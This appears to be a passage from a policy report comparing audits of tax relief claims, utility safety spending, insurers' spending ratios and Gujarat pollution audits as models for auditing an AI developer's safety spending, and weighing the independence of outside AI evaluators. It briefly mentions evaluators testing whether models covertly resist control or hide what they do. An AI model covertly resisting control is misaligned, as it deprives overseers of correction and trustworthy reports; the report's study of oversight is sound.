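Supporters of the three candidates expect to find evidence of a false claim in different places. An accountant would look first at payroll and the price of chip time, a machine-learning reviewer at what the experiments were for, and a government examiner at anything the developer was reluctant to hand over. Nobody seems to have tested these expectations on AI safety spending. However, officials and auditors have long checked other claims in which a company gains by relabelling an ordinary cost. These include British companies' claims for research tax relief, Californian utilities' charges to customers for safety work, and American health insurers' claims to have spent the required minimum share of premiums on care.

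The insurers' rule looks most like a safety spending ratio, but tax authorities have better measurements of how often such claims are wrong.

### Research tax relief in the United Kingdom

British companies that do research and development pay less corporation tax or sometimes receive cash. The work must seek an advance in a field of science or technology and face an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field could not readily resolve. A technique that is new only to the company doesn't count. Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, checks a minority of claims.

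For several years HMRC underestimated how many claims were wrong. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports that HMRC first put error and fraud for 2020-21 at 3.6 percent of the relief, or £336 million. HMRC officers then examined in detail a random sample of smaller companies' claims, including ones that had raised no suspicion, and the estimate for the same year rose to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion. In the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, the rate went from 5.5 to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023).

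HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives the results of a second random sample of claims, for 2021-22. The overall rate of error and fraud that year was 17.6 percent, or £1.3 billion out of £7.6 billion. The table breaks down the smaller companies' claims, in percent.

| Group of claims | Fully correct | No qualifying research at all | Some research, but overclaimed | Wrong share of the money claimed |
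|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in the scheme | 49 | 30 | 21 | 25 |
| Spending over £1 million | 75 | 6 | 19 | 12 |
| Manufacturing | 52 | 26 | 22 | 15 |
| Hotels and catering | 16 | 57 | 28 | 91 |
| First-time claimants | 41 | 46 | 13 | 64 |

Most of the errors did not look like fraud. HMRC found signs of it in fewer than 10 percent of the cases, which accounted for about 5 percent of the money. HMRC's example is a small restaurant whose adviser suggests that developing recipes is research, wins it £4,000 of relief and keeps £1,600 as a fee. A tax inspector can reject that claim without scientific training.

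Large claims went wrong in a different way. Only 6 percent of those above £1 million contained no research, while 19 percent mixed real research with costs that did not qualify. So about three quarters of the faulty large claims included some real research. D would belong in this group, since it certainly does safety research and the doubt is about how much related work it has also counted as safety.

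Professional help made little difference to the accuracy of claims. Just over half the claims came through a specialist research-relief agent, and 28 percent of the money in those was wrongly claimed, against 21 percent in the others. An earlier HMRC analysis found that companies whose advisers belonged to a professional body made faulty claims about as often as other companies, though less of the money they claimed was wrong.

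### What tax inspectors could not judge

HMRC's officers have had to decide whether work on software, fungi and infrared heaters involved a scientific advance and so qualified for R&D tax relief. Jim Harra, then head of HMRC, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in April 2024 that his staff were tax inspectors, "not software engineers or rocket scientists". HMRC therefore asked companies to show that they had thought through why their work qualified. Officers could also consult scientists in other government departments, and ministers had just announced a panel of outside experts.

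Companies and their advisers had been complaining for some time. The Chartered Institute of Taxation (CIOT, 2023) complained to HMRC that officers misapplied the law, refused meetings and did not seem to engage with companies' technical experts. In a 2024 briefing for members of parliament, ICAEW blamed inadequately trained staff for long enquiries into genuine claims, and said that officers often opened enquiries with little or no review of the evidence. It also reported a lack of confidence in the statistics HMRC used to justify its approach. Both bodies represent people on the other side of the enquiries, but HMRC accepted part of the criticism, upholding 207 of the 475 complaints about research claims that it decided in 2023-24.

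The officers' skill matters for the error rate too, because HMRC counts a claim as wrong when its officer concludes that it is. Suppose that officers spotted every claim with no research in it, but also threw out one in ten of the claims that did contain some. They would reject 30 percent of claims, the published figure, if only about 22 percent were really empty:

0.222 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.222) = 0.30

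The one-in-ten figure is invented, and HMRC does not appear to have published a figure for its officers' mistakes. But the line between no research and some research seems hard to draw. Harra told the Treasury Committee that about one in seven claims in the first random sample deserved no relief at all. In the second sample the share was 30 percent, though the proportion of fully correct claims had barely changed. HMRC says it had improved its method and that the two figures are not comparable, so the change in method accounts for some of the difference.

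Appeals give only weak evidence of who was right. HMRC and the company agreed on the outcome of 89 percent of the checks they settled in 2023-24, but a small company may agree because a dispute would cost more than the relief. When companies asked for a formal review, HMRC staff who had not made the original decision upheld it in 214 of the 251 cases they finished. Only one case reached a tribunal that year, and HMRC won it. A few months later, HMRC lost a case on AI. Get Onbord, a start-up, had claimed relief for software that automated identity checks on new customers, and HMRC thought the company had only combined existing tools. The tribunal accepted the evidence of the company's technical witness, and HMRC had not called an expert of its own in response.

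D's engineers could defend a label in the same way. An examiner with full legal powers but no one able to evaluate their scientific arguments would have to accept their account or reject it on instinct.

### Why the British error rate fell

The rate has since dropped sharply. In its latest annual report, HMRC estimates that 6.4 percent of research relief for 2023-24, or £493 million, was wrong, with a range of 3.8 to 11.1 percent. The rate was 11.1 percent in the smaller companies' scheme and 3.2 percent in the other scheme, which large companies mostly use. For each of the following two years, HMRC gives an illustrative figure of 5.3 percent, which rests partly on its own view of how well its reforms have worked.

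HMRC only began recruiting its expert panel in May 2025, too late to explain the improvement. The earlier changes were mostly to paperwork and staffing. Since August 2023 companies have had to file online, describe their projects, name the officer responsible for the claim and identify any adviser. Before that, about half had sent no extra information with their claims. HMRC also increased its staff working on research claims from around 100 in 2020-21 to more than 500, and the government cut the relief for many smaller companies, so a doubtful claim was worth less.

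*R&D tax relief reform "isn't enough" to prevent bogus claims, inquiry finds* (Accountancy Age, January 2023) reported that a House of Lords committee expected the new compliance rules to fail because HMRC lacked resources and expertise. The committee was partly right, but HMRC found the resources, and the error rate fell before it had much more scientific expertise. After the rules changed, claims fell from 83,240 for 2021-22 to 65,690 for 2022-23. The amount claimed fell most in arts and entertainment and in hospitality, where HMRC expects little research. Companies with weak claims probably stopped making them once they expected questions.

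That helps with restaurants but is less reassuring about a developer with hundreds of genuine researchers who can all write a convincing project description. HMRC's much lower figure for large businesses, an illustrative 1.3 percent, comes from a method it used for the first time this year. Experienced caseworkers reviewed random samples of large companies' claims at their desks, without opening full enquiries, and considered whether HMRC's original selection of claims to investigate had picked up the errors.

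If 1.3 percent of D's $2.0 billion were wrong, the overstatement would be $26 million, far below the $100 million that an accountant might treat as material. At the 12 percent error rate that officers found in the larger claims in the random sample, it would be $240 million, and D's ratio would be 17.6 percent. Some of the difference between the two rates is surely because big companies usually keep better records and employ good tax staff, but some may be because their claims were checked less thoroughly. HMRC's estimate for smaller companies more than quadrupled once officers examined a random sample in depth, and nobody has published the same exercise for large ones.

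The National Audit Office, which audits the government's accounts, was not satisfied with the progress. It reported that its head had qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025-26 accounts because of error and fraud in research relief and child benefit.

In May 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had considered requiring an independent, qualified professional to attest every research claim above a set size, which would be very close to an attestation of D's ratio. Livermore (2025), in *Research*, a written answer for the Treasury, replied that companies assess their own entitlement and that HMRC's guidance explains how a competent professional can help them. He pointed to the expert panel and to a consultation on approving more claims in advance, but made no commitment on attestation. Tax specialists doubted that HMRC's existing team could handle advance approval, according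 to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Urged to Hire More Specialists to Clear R&D Claims* (2025).

### A scientist and an accountant: Canada and Australia

In Canada, a research and technology advisor generally decides whether work qualifies as scientific research and experimental development for tax relief, and a financial reviewer examines the spending, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's guide *The SR&ED Review Process*. The two report to different managers, so a disagreement between them can reach two people with different training before anyone settles it.

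Canada Revenue Agency's *Claim Review Manual for Research and Technology Advisors* requires both officials to coordinate from the start of every review and to document their relevant dealings with each other. The agency's *Financial Claim Review Manual* describes parallel reviews in which the findings of one official "can profoundly impact the other".

Suppose a company claims C$1 million for four projects of equal cost. The advisor decides that one was routine quality testing, which Canadian law excludes, so the reviewer removes its C$250,000. The reviewer then notices that payroll for another project stopped in March, though the company's report describes trials in June. Someone reading only the report would miss the problem, and the invoices alone might suggest a clerical mistake. Once the reviewer mentions it, the advisor can ask who ran the trials and whether they took place.

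The same exchange would help reviewers check D's compute claim. A financial reviewer who found that a safety job had run on the newest and most expensive chips could ask the technical reviewer whether the experiment needed them. Under the American attestation rules, the accountant alone would be responsible for the outcome.

Since 1 April 2026, Canadian companies have also been able to seek approval while they plan their research, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Innovate with confidence* (2026). Advance approval would make it harder for D to claim a safety purpose for a training run after the model had sold well. A reviewer would still need to check the run logs to see whether the team followed the approved plan.

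Australia has gone further and divided the job between two agencies. Companies register their research activities with the industry department, which acts for a board called Industry Innovation and Science Australia, and then claim the money from the Australian Taxation Office. Registering doesn't mean the department accepts the work as research. If there is doubt, the board can examine the activities and issue a finding that binds the tax office. The tax office checks whether the company really spent the amount it reported on those activities.

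The Australian definition also covers work that only partly serves research. Core activities are experiments that aim to produce new knowledge and whose outcome nobody could know in advance. Supporting activities must relate directly to those experiments. If they also produce goods or services, they count only when the company's dominant purpose in doing them is to support the research. A mining company that sells the ore from a trial must therefore show that it dug up the ore mainly to support the research. This test closely resembles the main-purpose rule for overlapping work and requires similar evidence of intention.

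The board that judges the science can still get the law wrong. It refused Moreton Resources' claim for trials of a method for turning underground coal into gas, and a tribunal agreed. In 2019 the Full Federal Court held that the tribunal had read the definition too narrowly, because work on an existing technology at a new site could still be experimental. The same year, Australia's small business ombudsman criticised the two agencies for reviewing claims long after companies had spent the money.

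Neither country appears to publish an error rate from random checks like HMRC's. Pairing a scientist with an accountant addresses British companies' complaint and seems the better way to handle a difficult claim. But no figures show that Canada catches more than Britain does, and Canadian officials might agree with each other and still be wrong.

### Gas pipelines and power lines in California

On 9 September 2010 a high-pressure gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. PG&E's customers pay rates that the California Public Utilities Commission approves based on expected costs, including pipeline maintenance. A utility may generally change its priorities during the period the rates cover, so PG&E did not break a rule each time it spent less than forecast on a particular job. But if a utility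 keeps cutting maintenance, its shareholders gain from money that customers paid for safety.

The commission's staff hired Overland Consulting, a firm that specialises in utility accounts, to compare what PG&E had collected and spent from 1996 to 2010. Overland reported that PG&E had spent less than its rates provided, by about $39 million for operating and maintaining gas transmission pipelines and about $93 million for capital spending. Over the years Overland examined, the gas transmission and storage business had brought in about $430 million more than it needed to earn its permitted profit.

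PG&E disputed the benchmark. Its gas transmission rates came largely from negotiated settlements that did not set a sum for every kind of work, so Overland had to reconstruct what customers had supposedly paid for. An expert witness for PG&E made his own comparison, which was more favourable to the company. Both sides had the same ledgers but disagreed about how much should have been spent. D and a regulator would have the same disagreement if a law required "adequate" safety spending without setting a percentage.

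Accountants could measure the shortfall but could not tell whether the rest of the money had made the pipeline safer. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that PG&E's records described the section that burst as seamless pipe, when it was actually made of short pieces with badly welded seams. PG&E had inspected the line with a method designed to find external corrosion but unable to detect defective seams. Because PG&E had carried out and paid for the inspection, an accountant would have been right to classify it as pipeline safety spending.

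In 2015 the commission imposed $1.6 billion in penalties on PG&E, including an order that shareholders pay for $850 million of gas safety work. PG&E could have defeated the order's purpose by counting work that customers were already funding.

California utilities had a stronger reason to relabel costs after the wildfires of 2017 and 2018. The state requires them to publish fire prevention plans, and they can record the extra cost of this work in special accounts and later ask the commission to let them recover it from customers. Ordinary rates already pay for routine work such as trimming trees and replacing poles, so a utility that moved some of that work into its wildfire accounts could charge customers for it twice.

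The state's wildfire safety office commissioned the accounting firm Crowe to audit what the three largest private utilities had spent under their 2019 and 2020 plans. A central question in such reviews is whether the costs are incremental, meaning that ordinary rates don't already cover them. An accountant can test this by comparing the wildfire accounts with the forecasts used to set those rates. The test is harder when a crew clears branches for both wildfire prevention and routine maintenance on the same day.

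In September 2020 PG&E asked to recover about $1.28 billion from customers for wildfire prevention, emergencies and some other work. After consumer advocates challenged the request, the parties settled at about $1.04 billion, and the commission later approved the deal. The reduction of about $240 million doesn't show that PG&E mislabelled that spending, since the parties also argued about whether it had spent the money sensibly.

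Regulators found a different problem when they looked at where the crews had worked. In April 2021 the commission placed PG&E under closer supervision because less than 5 percent of its intensive tree clearing in 2020 had been on the 20 power lines that the company ranked as most dangerous. PG&E responded with a plan that gave priority to its riskiest lines. The invoices might all have been genuine, and the work was plainly wildfire prevention, so finding the problem required comparing where the work was done with where the risk was highest.

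A developer could do the same with safety research without lying. It could spend heavily on making its chatbot politer and very little on studying whether its most capable model hides what it is doing. Unless the audit criteria covered which problems the developer chose to study, neither an accountant nor a technical auditor would have grounds to object.

### Health insurers and the cost of quality

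The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set a minimum spending ratio for American health insurers. They must spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and on improving its quality if they sell to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent if they sell to large employers. Otherwise they have to refund the difference. For 2011, the first year, they paid back about $1.1 billion. The calculation, usually called the medical loss ratio, is:

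ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

Take an insurer in the 80 percent group with $1 billion in premiums and $50 million in taxes and fees. It pays $740 million in claims and spends $10 million on quality improvement, so its ratio is 750 / 950, or 78.9 percent. It needed to spend $760 million, so it owes its customers $10 million. If it moves $10 million of administrative costs into quality improvement, the ratio becomes exactly 80 percent and the refund disappears. Below the minimum, every relabelled dollar saves the insurer a dollar. (The real calculation averages three years and makes some adjustments for small insurers.)

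Claims are fairly easy to check, because a doctor or hospital has sent a bill for each one. Insurers have some freedom in what they count as quality improvement. Federal regulations require these activities to improve health in ways that can be measured, and to rest on accepted medical evidence. A programme that helps patients avoid a second hospital stay would count. The rules exclude marketing and work designed mainly to control costs, among other things.

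Insurers report their own figures each year, and their chief executives and finance chiefs sign them. Staff of the Department of Health and Human Services examine some of the insurers. They found that several had counted a share of general overheads as quality improvement. These overheads included office rent, lawyers' and executives' salaries, travel, company parties and marketing. An insurer could argue that nurses who run a health programme need offices and telephones. The regulations had not said clearly whether such indirect costs counted, and only some insurers included them.

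Examiners also found that some insurers' medical claims included bonuses to doctors and hospitals that depended on the insurer's own ratio rather than on the quality of care. If the ratio was heading below the minimum, the insurer could pay a medical group, sometimes one with the same owner, instead of refunding customers, and every payment would have a recipient and a bank record.

In 2022 the department tightened both rules. Insurers may now count only spending directly related to improving quality, and only bonuses tied to documented clinical or quality standards. Some insurers objected, correctly, that programmes can't run without computer systems and support staff, but the new rule left examiners with much less to argue about. Examiners had been able to find the rent and the parties without help from doctors, but they had needed a definition that let them reject those costs.

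The department had earlier tried to avoid the problem by letting insurers claim a fixed 0.8 percent of premiums as quality improvement, starting with the 2017 reporting year, without showing what they had spent. It chose that figure because insurers had been reporting about that much on average. This saved paperwork, but an insurer that spent nothing received the same credit as one that ran several good programmes. A federal court struck the option down in 2021, and the department withdrew it. A safety spending law that gave each developer a standard allowance for overlapping work would have the same weakness, though fixed fractions for particular projects would require the projects to exist.

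D could still get round the rule by giving an inflated grant to a research institute it controlled. The economists Richard Frank and Conrad Milhaupt warned in 2023 that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal programme for older people, can own the medical practices they pay. Those insurers face a similar 85 percent minimum. If an insurer pays its own clinic $120 for a visit worth $100, all $120 counts as care, and the group keeps the extra $20. An auditor could find out who owned D's institute, but would then have to work out a fair price for research that nobody else had bought.

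### Which errors needed which auditor

No case gives a complete count of errors by type, so sorting them takes some judgement. The table lists the mistakes from these cases that D could repeat.

| What went wrong | Where | Who could see it | What D might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheads counted as quality improvement | Health insurers | Examiners with the ledgers, once the rule was clear | Charge safety teams for marketing or unrelated offices |
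| Customers paying twice for the same job | Risk in utilities' wildfire accounts | Accountants comparing two sets of accounts | Count a project as safety and also leave it out of the research total |
| Spending below the sum collected | PG&E's pipelines | Accountants, after reconstructing a yardstick | Announce a safety budget and not use it |
| No research in the claim | British restaurants | A tax inspector with a project description | Label a product training run as safety |
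| Real research with other work added | Larger British claims | A scientist working with someone who knew the costs | Count all preference training as safety |
| Real safety work that missed the main danger | PG&E's inspections and tree clearing | Engineers | Study minor harms and neglect severe ones |

Accountants did best where a label conflicted with a record made for another purpose, such as a rate forecast, a rent invoice or payroll. D's chip leases would provide the same kind of check, but nobody outside the company has a record to check its job labels against.

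An inspector without scientific training can also do a lot with a good form. Once British companies had to describe their projects and name their advisers, many of the worst claims seem to have disappeared without any scientist reading them. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a short description of each large compute job, dated before the job began and signed by the person responsible. This would catch careless labels and might discourage dishonest ones, because someone's name would be on them. It would do little against a researcher who honestly believed that a commercially useful experiment was mainly about safety.

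Clearer rules solved the problem with insurers' overheads, and they could remove several of D's disputes too. A regulator could exclude general overheads, require chip time to be counted at actual cost, and refuse to count payments to organisations the developer controls. None of this needs a new kind of auditor. Definitions work less well when the same activity has two purposes. Australia's test of dominant purpose is carefully drafted, but officials still have to decide what a company was trying to do.

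Scientists were needed both to separate research from the ordinary work around it and to judge whether genuine safety work addressed the right risk. Only the first task would affect D's ratio under most proposed definitions. Expertise also has to reach the person making the decision. For years, HMRC could consult government scientists, yet companies complained that the officers handling their cases did not understand the work. Canada gives the scientific decision to someone with a technical background and requires that person to talk to the accountant.

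Government powers helped less with classification than the case for examiners might suggest. HMRC can demand documents and impose penalties, but it lost to Get Onbord because it had no technical answer to the company's case. It benefited more from being able to choose claims at random across thousands of companies. There are only a handful of AI developers, so a regulator would have to sample projects instead, including some from each company that look ordinary. Checking only suspicious projects could repeat HMRC's mistake of 2020-21, when its first estimate missed about 70 percent of the error it later found.

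## Does it matter who pays and chooses the auditor?

Five specialists could each review D's overlapping work honestly and still disagree. Suppose that, under a main-purpose rule, they would put D's safety spending ratio at 16, 16.5, 17, 17.5 and 18 percent. If D knows roughly how each of them thinks and may choose, it will hire the one who would report 18 percent. If a regulator picks one at random, the average result is 17 percent. With a legal minimum of 17.5 percent, D is sure to comply if it chooses the specialist, but has only a 40 percent chance if the regulator picks at random. A vaguer definition of safety spending would widen the range of honest answers and increase what D gains from choosing.

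Some auditors also report things they know to be false. A field experiment in India measured how often this happened when factories hired their own auditors, and how much a different way of choosing and paying them reduced it.

### How auditors lose their independence

An auditor whose client pays the fee and can hire someone else next year has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. This incentive is strongest for accounting firms, since a large company may keep the same one for decades. Nonprofit evaluators often charge nothing, but a developer can decline to invite them back for its next model. A developer could not dismiss a government examiner.

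A firm that also sells advice to its audit client has more income to lose if it displeases that client. In 2000 the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt the next year, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors of US public companies from selling them many other services. A firm that attested D's ratio without auditing its accounts would probably fall under the AICPA's independence code, which is looser. Accounting firms already have business ties to developers. Deloitte's partnership with Anthropic, for example, includes certification for 15,000 Deloitte professionals and plans for a joint centre of expertise.

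An adviser may also end up checking its own work. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. The piece is an opinion article for *Fortune* by Avani Desai, who runs the compliance specialist Schellman. If D had paid a consultancy to set up its job labels, the same consultancy should not attest the ratio.

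Reviewers who hope to work for D may hesitate to accuse it. This applies to technical auditors and examiners with research skills, because developers want to hire them, but less to accountants, because D needs far fewer of them.

Control over access matters most for technical evaluators. An accountant who can't see the records can withhold an opinion that D may need by law, so D has a reason to cooperate. No law requires D to have a METR report, and METR can't examine an unreleased model without D's consent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the resulting power relationship as lopsided. Examiners, unlike METR, could demand the records they need from D.

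Finally, a client can keep the scope narrow. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts, so two developers could both comply while undergoing very different checks. Her firm sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. Examiners set their own scope, though their political superiors might narrow it.

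### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside firm measure their emissions every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, which sent its report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could lose the certificate for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

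Nobody involved trusted the results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently skipped some readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They left about half under the old system and chose 233 at random for a new one, which differed in four ways:

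- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the engineers would check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

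Near the end of the trial, the same engineers took repeat readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 percent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent. In the auditors' reports, 73 percent of particle readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit.

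The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the trial. This result also counts against the view of Max Bazerman and other psychologists that an auditor closely involved with a client can't be impartial. Some false reporting remained, since 39 percent of particle readings under the new system were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

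Factories responded to more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The fall came from the dirtiest factories and was almost all in water pollution. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders, so they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group made the estimated fall larger. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers believe the readings were real.

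The trial introduced all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers and auditors might have begun to collude later. They also caution against assuming the same results in other industries.

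### Applying the design to a handful of developers

A central fund and a fixed fee would be easy to copy. Random assignment is harder with six developers and perhaps five suitable audit teams. If one team sells software to D and the head of another left D last year, three teams would remain in the draw for D, which would still stop D from choosing the most generous reviewer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books, as they would at D.

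Gujarat's accuracy bonus would work badly for audits of AI safety spending. It ranked 27 audit firms against each other, and with five teams a single unusual project could decide who lost money. It also assumed that the second reading was right. In Gujarat, the engineers who took that reading used the same instruments as the auditors to measure the same chemical, but two honest reviewers in the earlier example disagreed about 20 of D's 100 projects. Paying auditors for matching a second reviewer would encourage them to guess what most people think.

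The repeat checks could still work if the regulator looked at the direction of the disagreements. Suppose a second team re-reads 20 of the 100 projects and disagrees about four. Honest reviewers should err about equally in both directions, so the chance that all four favour D is (1/2)^4, or about 6 percent, which is too weak as evidence to accuse anyone. If the same auditor examines two developers for three years, however, the regulator collects 120 repeat checks and about 24 disagreements. With an unbiased auditor, 18 or more of those would favour the client only about 1 percent of the time. The test would not show whether the auditor was biased by money or just generous, but a regulator should want to replace that auditor in either case.

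Penalties matter as well. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on a bad report. If D faced no consequence for a ratio below the minimum, an honest auditor would make the figure more accurate but might not lead D to do more safety work.

### PwC and Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required an independent professional to report on Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PwC, and the FTC had to approve the choice. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

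In December 2015, during that period, the *Guardian* reported that an app developer had passed data on Facebook users to a firm connected with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. An earlier PwC report, also favourable, covered 2014, when the developer collected most of the data. Facebook asked those involved to delete the data but did not tell the FTC. It later said that up to 87 million people might have been affected. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the 2012 settlement.

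Payment may have influenced PwC, since it had work from Facebook that could last until 2032. But there seems to be no public evidence that Facebook pressed PwC to soften a report, and PwC did record some facts that were unwelcome to Facebook. In 2018 Senator Ron Wyden disclosed that PwC, in its first report, had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how certain phone makers handled users' data. The FTC had the full report, but the public version omitted that passage, and the overall conclusion was still favourable.

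The audit's scope was a bigger problem than who chose and paid the auditor. PwC had to judge whether Facebook's controls worked, using criteria that Facebook had adapted from an accounting profession privacy framework. Until 2015, Facebook let many apps collect data about a user's friends and relied heavily on its terms to stop developers from passing the data on. An auditor could confirm that those terms existed without checking where the data had gone.

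A lack of competence is harder to blame. The developer handed over the data outside Facebook's systems, so an engineer examining those systems would not have seen it happen. An engineer might have pressed harder on the obvious weakness that Facebook could not take the data back, but privacy campaigners had already complained about friends' data for years.

The FTC's 2019 order mostly dealt with scope and evidence. It required the assessor to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on statements from Facebook's managers. It also let the FTC remove the assessor, though Facebook still paid. If D wrote its own definition of safety spending, paying the auditor from a central fund would not prevent a repeat of the 2012 problem.

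### What evaluators receive from developers

METR has one of the strictest published positions on funding. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that it lives on donations, raised $71 million in six months, and refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give it free access to their models and credits to run them. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and it employs other former laboratory staff.

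David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This addresses concerns about fees but not about shared careers and donors. METR also disclosed the terms of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It said that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text.

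AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier AI audits, accepts money from people with ties to AI developers. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that its donors, besides AIUC, include several current and former employees of AI developers, but no current executives, and that no donor provides most of its money. Another donor is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Five AI companies have offered AVERI free credits. Brundage defends the employees' donations as coming from "people who know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Employees may want more scrutiny than their managers do, but many also own shares that could lose value after a damaging audit. The conflict matters less for a think tank than for an auditor, but AVERI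 plans some pilot audits.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, in 2025. When OpenAI hired Goodfire as an outside assessor the following year, the assessor was therefore partly owned by a rival. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work.

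### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

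AFP reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that the company thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". METR planned to use its own funds. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers wrote in a public letter that, at a minimum, independent evaluators should not belong to AI developers, have other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on their findings.

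Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture, including training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a different test, that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with yearly revenue of around $70 billion, could plausibly pass this test. But it also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, and those customers might hesitate to use Claude if Accenture published a damaging report.

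Evaluators work under considerably different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangements, and Mowshowitz quotes the ones OpenAI announced on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
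| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
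| Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, for six weeks | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly dispute any redaction. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get larger teams and rotating staff, and that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic also invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement, which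 a bank can't do with its examiners.

OpenAI's terms leave it with more control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research also defends its own role, calling its right to explain publicly the limits of its work an essential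 part of the agreement.

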